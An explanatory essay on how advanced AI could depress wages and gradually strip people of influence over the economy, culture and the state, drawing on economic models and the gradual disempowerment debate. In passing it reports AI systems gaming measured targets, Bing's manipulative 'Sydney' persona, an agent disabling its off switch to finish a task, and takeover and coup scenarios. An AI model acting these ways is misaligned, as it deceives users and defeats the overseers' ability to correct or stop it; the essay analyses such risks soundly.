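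### What could save the bookkeepers' jobs

A law that applied to both firms could change the result, for example by requiring a person to prepare every set of accounts. But if the shops could buy bookkeeping from a country that had no such law, both firms would lose their clients to foreign competitors.

Taxing the AI system more than $30 per client would also make people the cheaper option. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on AI use, collected at the point of sale. They note that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital, which gives firms another reason to automate. But their illustrative rate of 10% would raise the cost of the AI only from $20 to $22. They would also exempt sales between businesses, so the bookkeeping firms might pay no tax.

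Customers may prefer to deal with people. If human bookkeeping costs $55 a month and automated bookkeeping costs $25, a shopkeeper would keep a human bookkeeper if dealing with a person was worth more than an extra $30 a month to them. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh of the University of Virginia discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society might reserve for people even after machines can do them. They also report two reasons this might not last. People may find it hard to defend human judges if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and robots may become hard to tell from people.

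The jobs may also include tasks that machines do badly. Econlib gives the example of radiologists. Algorithms have become better than radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but radiologists also talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors, and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) has a simple formula for the probability that machines can do a whole job. If a job consists of τ core tasks drawn independently from all tasks, and machines can do a fraction β of all tasks, the probability is β^τ. If every job has ten core tasks, machines that can do 90% of tasks can do 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of jobs completely, so 65% still need a person. When machines can do 99% of tasks, only about 10% of jobs still need one. Jobs could therefore seem safe for a long time and then disappear quickly. The formula may also make jobs look safer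 than they are, because if machines do nine-tenths of the work, a firm may need only one person where it used to employ ten.

### Firms that lose each other's customers

Dismissed workers have less to spend, which can hurt the firms that dismissed them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms that foresee this would not limit layoffs.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, seven identical firms can each pay a person 1 to do a task or pay 0.30 for AI to do it, a saving of 0.70. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income, a net loss of 70%, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The firm that automates loses only a seventh of that, 0.05, and its rivals lose the rest.

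Each task also costs more to integrate than the last, with a cost equal to the fraction of tasks the firm has already automated. A firm therefore stops at 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. If the seven firms could decide together, they would subtract the whole loss of 0.35 and stop at 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. Owners' profits rise by about 0.016 per task at the competitive level and 0.061 at the cooperative one, so owners lose almost three-quarters of the possible gain to competition.

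In this model, each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement to limit automation would fail because every firm would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on profits or a universal basic income would not change that choice, although a basic income would help people who lost their jobs. A tax of 0.30 on each automated task would reduce automation to the level firms would choose if they cooperated.

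The result depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase sales, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

### Comparative advantage

People may still be worth hiring even when machines are better at everything. The usual argument for this relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than another producer would.

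Imagine an economy with two goods, A and B.

| | Units of A in an hour | Units of B in an hour | Units of A given up for one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an hour, a person can make one unit of A or one unit of B, and a machine can make 100 units of A or 10 units of B. The machine is more productive at both, but people have a comparative advantage in B because each unit they make takes the place of only one unit of A, compared with ten for the machine. If the machine spends an hour on A instead of B, the economy gains 100 A and loses 10 B. Ten people can replace the lost B by switching from A to B for an hour, which reduces the output of A by 10. The economy then has as much B as before and 90 more units of A.

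Wages depend on whether machine-hours are scarce. Suppose A sells for $1 and there are too few machines to meet demand. A machine-hour can earn $100 making A, so it rents for $100, and a machine-made B costs $10. As long as machines have to make some of the B that people want, B sells for $10, and a person who makes one an hour can earn $10 an hour.

Now suppose that anyone can supply as many machine-hours as they like at a cost of $5 each. Competition brings the rent down to $5, so an A costs $0.05 to make and a B costs $0.50. Nobody will pay a person more than $0.50 to make a B.

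| | Machine-hours scarce | Machine-hours unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of a machine-hour | $100 | $5 |
| Price of A | $1 | $0.05 |
| Price of B | $10 | $0.50 |
| Hourly wage | $10 | $0.50 |
| Units of A that an hour's wage buys | 10 | 10 |

The wage falls by 95%, but it still buys ten units of A or one of B. If machines could make everything people need this cheaply, the lower wage would not harm workers.

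Food is different because it takes land and energy, which machines also use. Suppose a day's food costs $4, mostly for the use of land. A person earns that in 24 minutes at $10 an hour, but needs eight hours at $0.50 an hour. If data centre owners then bid for the same land and the price of food doubles, the person needs sixteen hours. This person still has a comparative advantage in making B and can always find work, but can't live on the wages.

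### Noah Smith's scarce machines

The economics blogger Noah Smith, the best-known optimist, accepts in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs.

In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so it should do engineering and the human doctor should see the patient, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

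This works if computing power is scarce. If another unit cost $5, the hospital would buy one for medicine and keep using the first for engineering. Patients could then get $1,000 worth of medicine for about $5, so a human doctor who provided a fifth as much could charge about $1.

Some readers object that computing power will become too cheap for Smith's argument to hold. He replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society bids up the price of AI's best uses, so using AI for anything else stays expensive. This holds as long as demand grows faster than supply, but not if firms can keep building machines at the same cost, because the price of a machine-hour then can't stay above the cost of supplying another.

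He doubts that they can. The cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, and the obstacles to making chips don't limit human workers. Figures in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* are evidence against his view. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the $100 machine-hour would cost $5 in about fourteen months. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. The cost figures come from tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, so they don't show that employers can replace workers at those prices, but they do make it risky to assume that machine-hours will stay scarce.

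The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that hiring a person uses no machine time. Suppose that in the example with A and B, a machine has to spend six minutes instructing each worker and checking their work for every hour worked. Those six minutes cost $10 when a machine-hour costs $100, and $0.50 when it costs $5. In both cases that equals the value of everything the worker produces, which leaves nothing for wages. Steve Newman makes a general objection of this kind in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, arguing that Smith's model rests on simplifications that no longer hold in a world with strong AI.

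Smith's position is more cautious than his headline. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he complained that many readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone. He had meant that such jobs were possible if something limited the amount of AI without also limiting people. He now says the economic danger is that AI takes so much land and energy that too little remains for people, and he favours some legal limit on data centres.

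### Matthew Barnett's scarce land

The same danger is central to the pessimists' case. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He guesses there is a one in three chance that within twenty years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within a hundred.

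His argument begins with a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. AGI counts as labour because it can do the same work as people.

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and AGI multiplies the supply of labour by a thousand. If capital and land stay the same, the wage falls by about 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by half, because only land has become scarcer relative to labour. Doubling productivity would then restore the original wage.

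So whether wages fall depends on how quickly technology improves. Barnett thinks it might improve quickly enough to keep wages from falling for many years after AGI arrives, but he expects this to end eventually because physics limits how productive an economy can become. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect growth to stop at some point, but it is almost useless for predicting the next twenty years. His shorter-term estimate relies more on the worry that AGI could multiply faster than factories and railways.

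His argument about comparative advantage is stronger. Comparative advantage guarantees that people can gain from trade, but not that they will earn any particular wage. When people are the only workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting shortage raises wages. Once AGI can replace them, wages can fall until they barely cover the energy an AGI needs, which may be much less than a person needs.

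Barnett does not predict that people would starve, because they could live on investments, government payments or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) develop this idea in *Life after work*, a post for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automating work. They expect full automation to make most people much better off even as their wages collapse. People who own shares in the machines could prosper, but those who own nothing would depend on others' willingness to support them, and without wages they may also lose the political influence to insist on that support.

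### What happened to the horses

People who fear for human workers often point to horses. When motor vehicles arrived, horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers fell sharply. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* explains that feed was getting cheaper at the time, but the city land needed for stables and the human time needed to look after horses became too valuable to use for them.

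Nobody hated the horses, just as Hawking's engineer does not hate ants, but their fate is a poor guide to what would happen to people. Horses could not own property or change trades, and their owners decided whether they were worth keeping alive. Many people own land, houses and pensions, and in a democracy they can vote to tax data centres. Smith thinks most governments would limit AI's energy use before letting their citizens starve.

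He also mentions a case that should worry anyone who relies on this, a famine in India in the late nineteenth century that killed millions of people. Historians think growing crops for sale made it worse. Markets allocated land to crops for richer buyers far away, and the starving could not vote out India's colonial government. Whether people would fare better than horses therefore depends on whether they keep some control over how land and energy are used.

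### Labour's share of income

Labour's share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay, can fall while wages rise. If an economy's income doubles from 100 to 200 and labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, workers' total pay still rises from 60 to 80. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that somewhat more automation today would raise average wages while lowering labour's share, although it might increase inequality and reduce pay in some industries.

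Few economists have modelled what happens as machines come close to being able to do all work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine would need to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do more of these tasks. In this model, the economy needs every task and cannot easily substitute one for another, so people earn high wages as long as some tasks still require human workers.

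Those high wages end before machines can do every task. Labour stops being scarce when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured in units that are equally productive in an automated task. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that fraction is 10/11, or about 91%. Too few human-only tasks then remain to keep everyone busy, so some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Wages start falling earlier. In one illustration with these quantities, they rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

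Investment can push wages back up, because extra machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. What happens to wages depends on how fast investment grows relative to automation, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks a year, for ever | Rise almost as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
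| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do every task |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some remain hard to automate | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

With the starting values of these simulations, the collapse takes the wage from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. The wage then stays there while output grows by 18% a year. Labour's share of output keeps shrinking, because it equals L/(K + L) once people and machines compete for the same tasks. As capital per unit of labour rises from ten units to 99, the share falls from 9% to 1%, though the wage hasn't changed.

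If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, labour's share of income depends on how quickly machines take those tasks over. With the same starting values, labour's share falls to zero if the stock of human-only tasks shrinks by more than 18% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep growing and labour's share approaches 100%, because capital becomes so plentiful that nearly all income goes to people doing the few tasks machines can't do. At slower rates, the share settles between zero and 100%.

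These results assume that people can always build more capital. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of the economy's income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. If AI also speeds up scientific research, better technology can make wages rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so their results don't show which would be stronger. A government could prevent the collapse by slowing automation, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

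In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines can already do all valuable work if they have enough computing power, and asks what happens as that power grows. He separates bottleneck work, which would hold back growth if it were not done, from supplementary work, which would not. Under his assumption, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" because computing power would have more important uses.

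In Restrepo's model, a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. The example with A and B follows the same rule. A machine makes as much B in a tenth of an hour as a person makes in an hour, so the person's hourly wage is a tenth of the machine's hourly rent, whether that rent is $100 or $5.

Labour's share of income approaches zero because the number of people is fixed while computing power keeps growing. If one unit of computing power could replace all human workers and the economy has 99 units, people receive 1% of the income. A smaller share need not make people poorer, and average wages in the model are higher after AGI than before. Workers with rare skills could still lose a great deal once machines learn to copy those skills.

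Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, and describe his results as predictions about a world with abundant computing resources, which may take a long time to arrive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work to the model and assumes it is much harder to automate than office work. Under one set of assumptions, labour's share falls to about half once machines do the office work and reaches zero only by year 100. If physical work can never be automated, the share stays above zero permanently.

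None of these models predicts that wages will fall below subsistence merely because machines become better than people. Wages fall most when something other than labour is scarce and cannot be increased, as in Barnett's argument. The models describe what happens after a country has adjusted, and the adjustment can be slow. Irwin and colleagues point to "Engel's Pause", from 1790 to 1830, when British workers' pay stagnated while output per worker grew quickly. A weaver who lost his work in 1790 might have died before wages recovered.

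### Jobs in 2026

Some companies already say AI is replacing their workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs it cut unnecessary. They also cite reports that technology firms laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025 and gave AI as a main reason in over half the cases. These announcements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because a manager who hired too many people may prefer to blame AI.

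Payroll records are more reliable than announcements. In August 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their research in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

The 19% is a gap between employment in the exposed jobs and employment elsewhere, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs to AI. The gap would be the same if employment fell by 19% in the exposed jobs and stayed the same elsewhere, or if it stayed the same in the exposed jobs and grew by 23% elsewhere. Firms can also end up with fewer young workers without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners.

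Remote work might explain part of the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, so people can often do them from home. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners for such jobs if beginners learn less without experienced colleagues nearby. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the original 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. To separate the two explanations, one could compare remote jobs that AI does badly with on-site jobs that AI does well. If AI rather than remote work is the cause, the gap should be wider in the on-site jobs.

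Most American firms do not yet report using AI, though the share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. That is fast growth, but the figure does not measure the work that AI does in each firm. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements counts as much as a bank that has automated its call centre.

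So far, there are signs of trouble for some young workers but no sign of a general collapse in jobs. It is too early to decide between Smith and Barnett. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages also rise at first.

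## From lost work to lost control of institutions

A country could lose most of its jobs without its people losing control of it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions because so many pensioners vote. In the economic-pressure account, votes would also lose their influence once a country no longer needed anyone's work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the best-known version. Their title refers to a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. In outline, they argue:

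1. Institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI could do what people now do for institutions, so institutions would need people less.
3. Competition punishes firms and states that keep people in these roles anyway.
4. When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they find it harder to keep their influence over the other two.
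5. Eventually people have too little influence left to get any of it back.

The dependence described in the first step protects people even when nobody is trying to protect them. A king who lets his peasants starve will have no harvest to tax, and a dictator's soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

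In this argument, people can lose influence without anyone wanting them to. A manager automates to keep her clients, as in the example of the two bookkeeping firms, and a general automates because a neighboring country's army already has.

### Two earlier versions

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He worried that machine learning would make people much better at getting "what we can measure". Suppose a city trains an AI system to reduce reported crime. The system could do this by preventing crimes or by making them tedious to report, which may be easier. If companies and ministries improve their figures in the same way, people will no longer be able to tell from those figures that life is getting worse.

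Christiano also worried that training would produce systems that try to expand their own influence, which could end in a sudden breakdown. Only this second danger requires systems with something like goals. A bad measure, such as the one that rewarded an agent for putting a bucket over its head, is enough to cause the first.

Christiano now puts more emphasis on a sudden takeover. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he estimates that the chance of one would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

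In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web". For example, a mine might sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. In the version that Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because these close deals sooner. Once the loop is complete, the companies don't need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to keep people safe. But the mine, steelworks and factory might still have human shareholders who could tell them to stop.

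### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers as pay, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. People are therefore the economy's main customers and suppliers, and firms mostly make what people want. If AI did the work, less money would go to workers, so they would have less influence over what firms make. Firms would also gain by letting AI choose suppliers and investments, since waiting for a person's approval takes time.

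Regulation may add to the pressure to replace workers, because employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that hardly apply to AI. Expectations may also add to it. A student who thinks AI will soon do all accounting is unlikely to spend four years learning it. Firms then find fewer accountants to hire and buy the AI sooner.

In the paper's account of culture, ideas and customs compete for followers. Until now they have needed living people to carry them, which has limited how harmful they could be. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, gave the example of the Cathars on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They were a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected violence and sex, and the sect has no followers today. AI systems could keep an idea like that going among themselves, no matter how much it harmed the people who adopted it.

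AI has helped an idea spread in at least one small case. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into "Sydney", an emotional and occasionally manipulative character. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. They accept that Sydney did little harm.

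*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It adds that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for this is mixed. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months, and found no significant change in how polarised those users were. The experiment could have missed slower or society-wide effects.

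People can rely on AI without losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, counts deference as disempowering only if it leads to harms such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not the user's own. A patient who follows good medical advice from a chatbot, for example, is not necessarily disempowered.

States depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and administer the law. A hypothetical example shows why the taxes matter. A government collects 100 a year in tax, 80 of it from wages. A tenth of all workers plan to strike for a year to demand a reform that would cost the government 3. Refusing would cost it 8 in lost tax, so it agrees to the reform. Later, AI companies pay most of the tax and wages bring in only 5. The same strike would now cost the government 0.5, less than the reform, so it can afford to ignore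 the workers.

Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Automated police and soldiers would weaken people's position further, since these machines would not refuse orders out of sympathy and could help a government stop a revolt before it started. Laws that AI drafts and interprets could become too complicated for citizens to challenge without AI.

In each domain, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet their basic needs or keep their basic freedoms.

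| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy | People cannot afford enough land, energy or food |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI makes most of what people see and read | Culture passes beyond human understanding or turns against people |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but votes change little | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat |

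Duvenaud told Wiblin, the podcast's host, that relative disempowerment might be comfortable and last a long time. He expects the danger to come later, when people have to compete with machines for scarce land or energy.

### Whether the loss would spread and last

The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would serve people only if the state did. Companies could also spend their profits on influencing the state, as tobacco companies did for decades.

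Duvenaud adds that people with no other way to get ahead would campaign full-time for a larger payment. If the total paid out were fixed, one group's gain would be another's loss, and a government that tolerated constant agitation might fall behind one that suppressed it. He concedes that the total need not be fixed.

Institutions can also improve one another. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 forum post that disputes much of the paper, asks why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another working well, given that they start out fairly good. For example, voters could tax AI companies and spend some of the money on independent newspapers. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the feedback could easily go either way. If so, the fourth step explains how a decline could spread once it had begun, but gives no reason to expect one.

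The fifth step needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence, with no realistic way to restore it. Delegating decisions is not enough to meet this definition, because people routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the rules. For example, a parliament that lets AI draft every law is still in control if it can dismiss the AI and govern without it.

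A country might slowly lose the ability to do the work it has automated. After forty years of automated tax collection, it might have nobody left who knows how to assess a tax bill. But people can relearn lost skills, so to show that the loss is permanent, the paper has to rule out every later chance of recovery. Its best reason for thinking the loss would be permanent is that an automated police force would take away revolution as a last resort.

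Duvenaud expects a gradual loss of control to end in a sudden one, such as a coup after much of the army has been automated. He sees a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100, but this estimate covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. It is a personal judgment, and neither he nor his co-authors have a model that produces such a number.

### Countries that live on oil

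Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate how a state that needs its citizens less can become less responsive to them.

Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. They claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries where citizens get free schooling and health care. But Saudi citizens have little control over their government, since the king appoints the national assembly, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

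Researchers disagree about whether oil causes unresponsive government. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, not only in the Middle East. He found some support for the idea that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for democracy, but also for other explanations, such as oil money paying for repression.

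Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that a country did not generally become more authoritarian as it relied more on oil. In 2014, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the harmful effect began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over the foreign companies that had been keeping much of the profit. Their explanation would fit the argument about AI, which concerns money that reaches the government, but the dispute leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

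Norway was a stable democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it still is. If strong institutions can survive a windfall, existing democracies may be safer than the comparison with oil states suggests. But Norway still needs its people, who do most of the country's work and pay a great deal of tax. No oil state has managed without human workers, soldiers and officials, so none of them fully tests the argument.

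The Gulf states also show that being needed does not guarantee influence. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but they cannot vote and have little say in government. Enslaved people had even less say, though whole economies depended on their work. People whose work an institution needs can use that need to bargain only if they are free to stop working.

### Objections and replies

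*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would stay rich because they would own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them would push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, so the systems could save very little. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%.

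Kulveit replied under the post that people may find it hard to own the right things when the economy is changing fast. English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the new wealth. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. Another reply pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, while someone who lives entirely on savings may starve if they lose them. The post proposes that the state give everyone money, require them to invest it, and allow them to spend only the returns. That could work, but only while the state upheld the law. Without such a scheme, the argument from ownership applies only to people who own something.

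Kulveit argues that the vote might not preserve people's political power either, because formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king no longer has any real say over taxes or spending. A commenter objected that the monarchy's loss of power, with Charles I executed and James II deposed, looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. The same commenter thought persuasion had also played a part, since the French court read Voltaire. But Voltaire had few equally witty opponents, whereas people who wanted to keep power could use AI to make their case almost as entertaining as their critics'.

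Duvenaud expects voters to keep electing politicians who promise to protect human work, but he expects foreign competition to leave those politicians no good way to do it. This probably overstates the problem, at least for large countries. Democracies have banned child labour and restricted pollution even though rival countries could gain by allowing them. But those laws were affordable, and keeping people in jobs that AI could do far better might cost a country much more.

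Duvenaud calls loyal AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, since they could warn people what was happening and help them respond. But people cannot always avoid a disaster they have been warned about, and he gives the First World War as an example. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that was good at organising protests against them. People may also choose AI that would not warn them. The forum post describes a hypothetical market in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, so developers stop selling anything more honest. The post argues that this scenario is only partly convincing, because customers will insist on accurate answers where they can check them, and a system trained to be accurate there may be truthful elsewhere too.

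Even if people saw the danger coming, they would still have to agree to stop. The post describes this as quite easy, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. As an invented example, suppose two states each gain 3 a year by limiting automation together and 1 a year by racing. A state that breaks the agreement gains 5 in the first year, after which both race. Over ten years, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, so both do better by keeping it. But if the first state to break it gets a permanent lead worth 5 a year, breaking it is worth 50. The case for cooperation therefore depends on whether a state that breaks the agreement can get so far ahead that the other can no longer punish it.

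Cooperation has other obstacles. A co-author of the paper notes in a post that the parties would have to agree on how to share the benefits, and there is no obviously correct way to divide them. The co-author adds that each side's AI might have to inspect the other's before trusting its promises, and both sides might refuse to allow this for fear of giving away secrets.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. This is somewhat unfair, since they do discuss protest and regulation, although mostly to explain how these could fail. But Jedlička is right that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. In September 2026, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10%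 chance AI could kill us all?* described policymakers from Washington to Sacramento racing to impose new rules on AI, long before AI had replaced most workers. Such reactions make a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička expects them to include serious social conflict, so a good outcome is not certain.

Commenting on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim objected that none of this is new. He argued that even a large majority of citizens cannot reliably get a particular data centre closed today, that companies already ignore laws, and that a few people already hold much of the power. David Krueger, another of the paper's co-authors, largely agreed that gradual disempowerment continues an older trend, though he thought technology that turns money into influence had already contributed to it. He said Duvenaud would put more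 weight on the change that comes when people are no longer needed.

If Manheim is right, people have less control to lose than they think, which makes their usefulness a more important protection. Very bad governments have seldom killed most of their own people, perhaps partly because they needed them.

### If every AI system does what its user wants

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* bases its central objection on a case where developers have solved misalignment. It accepts that most people could still lose their influence, because states would no longer need them, but finds no good reason why the few who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs. These leaders could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen and tell their own systems to prevent it. The post's guess is that every human losing power despite obedient AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration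 of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that one has to specify whom the AI obeys. If a government's systems obey the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. If they obey the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose, and no particular person is in control. The post's response is that officials would foresee this and change the instructions.

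An elite could also gain control without planning to. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, told Qureshi that a small group could come to control the world's political and economic decisions through gradual changes as well as through coups. Everyone else would then lose almost as much control as they would under rule by machines. Among other remedies, she favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems so that the branches can check one another.

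GideonF's post describes eight ways the remaining few could lose control too, even if developers know how to build powerful AI systems that always shut down when asked. Some of these don't count here, because developers build disobedient systems anyway. The others don't require disobedience. The people in charge might hand over power because they believe AI deserves it, or a dictator might prefer an AI successor to a human one. A legislature might give AI systems a right not to be shut down. Or the off switch might work perfectly but be too costly to use.

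Suppose AI runs all of a country's food deliveries, the shops hold three days' supply, and people would need six months to rebuild a system they could run themselves. The minister in charge can switch the AI off at any time, but the country would run out of food on the fourth day. In the earlier calculation, an agent disabled its off switch because this helped it complete a task. Here the minister cannot safely use the switch even though the agent leaves it alone. She could regain control by first spending six months building a replacement, so her loss of control becomes permanent only if competition or politics always prevents her from doing that.

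On this account, most people could therefore lose their influence even if AI is fully obedient. For everyone to lose it, the last people in control would have to give up their power or be unable to use it for as long as the arrangement lasts. Obedience also makes the early stages more likely in one respect, because firms and governments will hand more work to systems they can trust.

### Whether the systems need goals

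People at a bank could lose control of its lending to a program that has no goals. Suppose the program only predicts which customers will repay a loan, and a manager makes every decision. Managers who go against its predictions lose money on average, so the bank promotes those who follow them. After some years, every manager follows its predictions. The bank's pursuit of profit is enough to explain this result.

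To replace people in nearly every job, AI systems would have to go beyond prediction. They would have to run companies, fight wars and carry out projects that last for years, which requires a stable goal. But an employer could supply that goal, and the system could drop it whenever the employer asked. The economic-pressure account does not assume that AI systems want power or even want to stay in operation. People could lose control of their institutions even if Andreessen is right that AI wants nothing.

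If AI systems did have goals of their own, the danger would be greater, because they would already hold positions that let them pursue those goals.

### Where people choose

Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People make choices both when they invent something and when they adopt it. In the L.A. Times, Krueger also describes people as the ones who act: "we are handing over more and more power to it."

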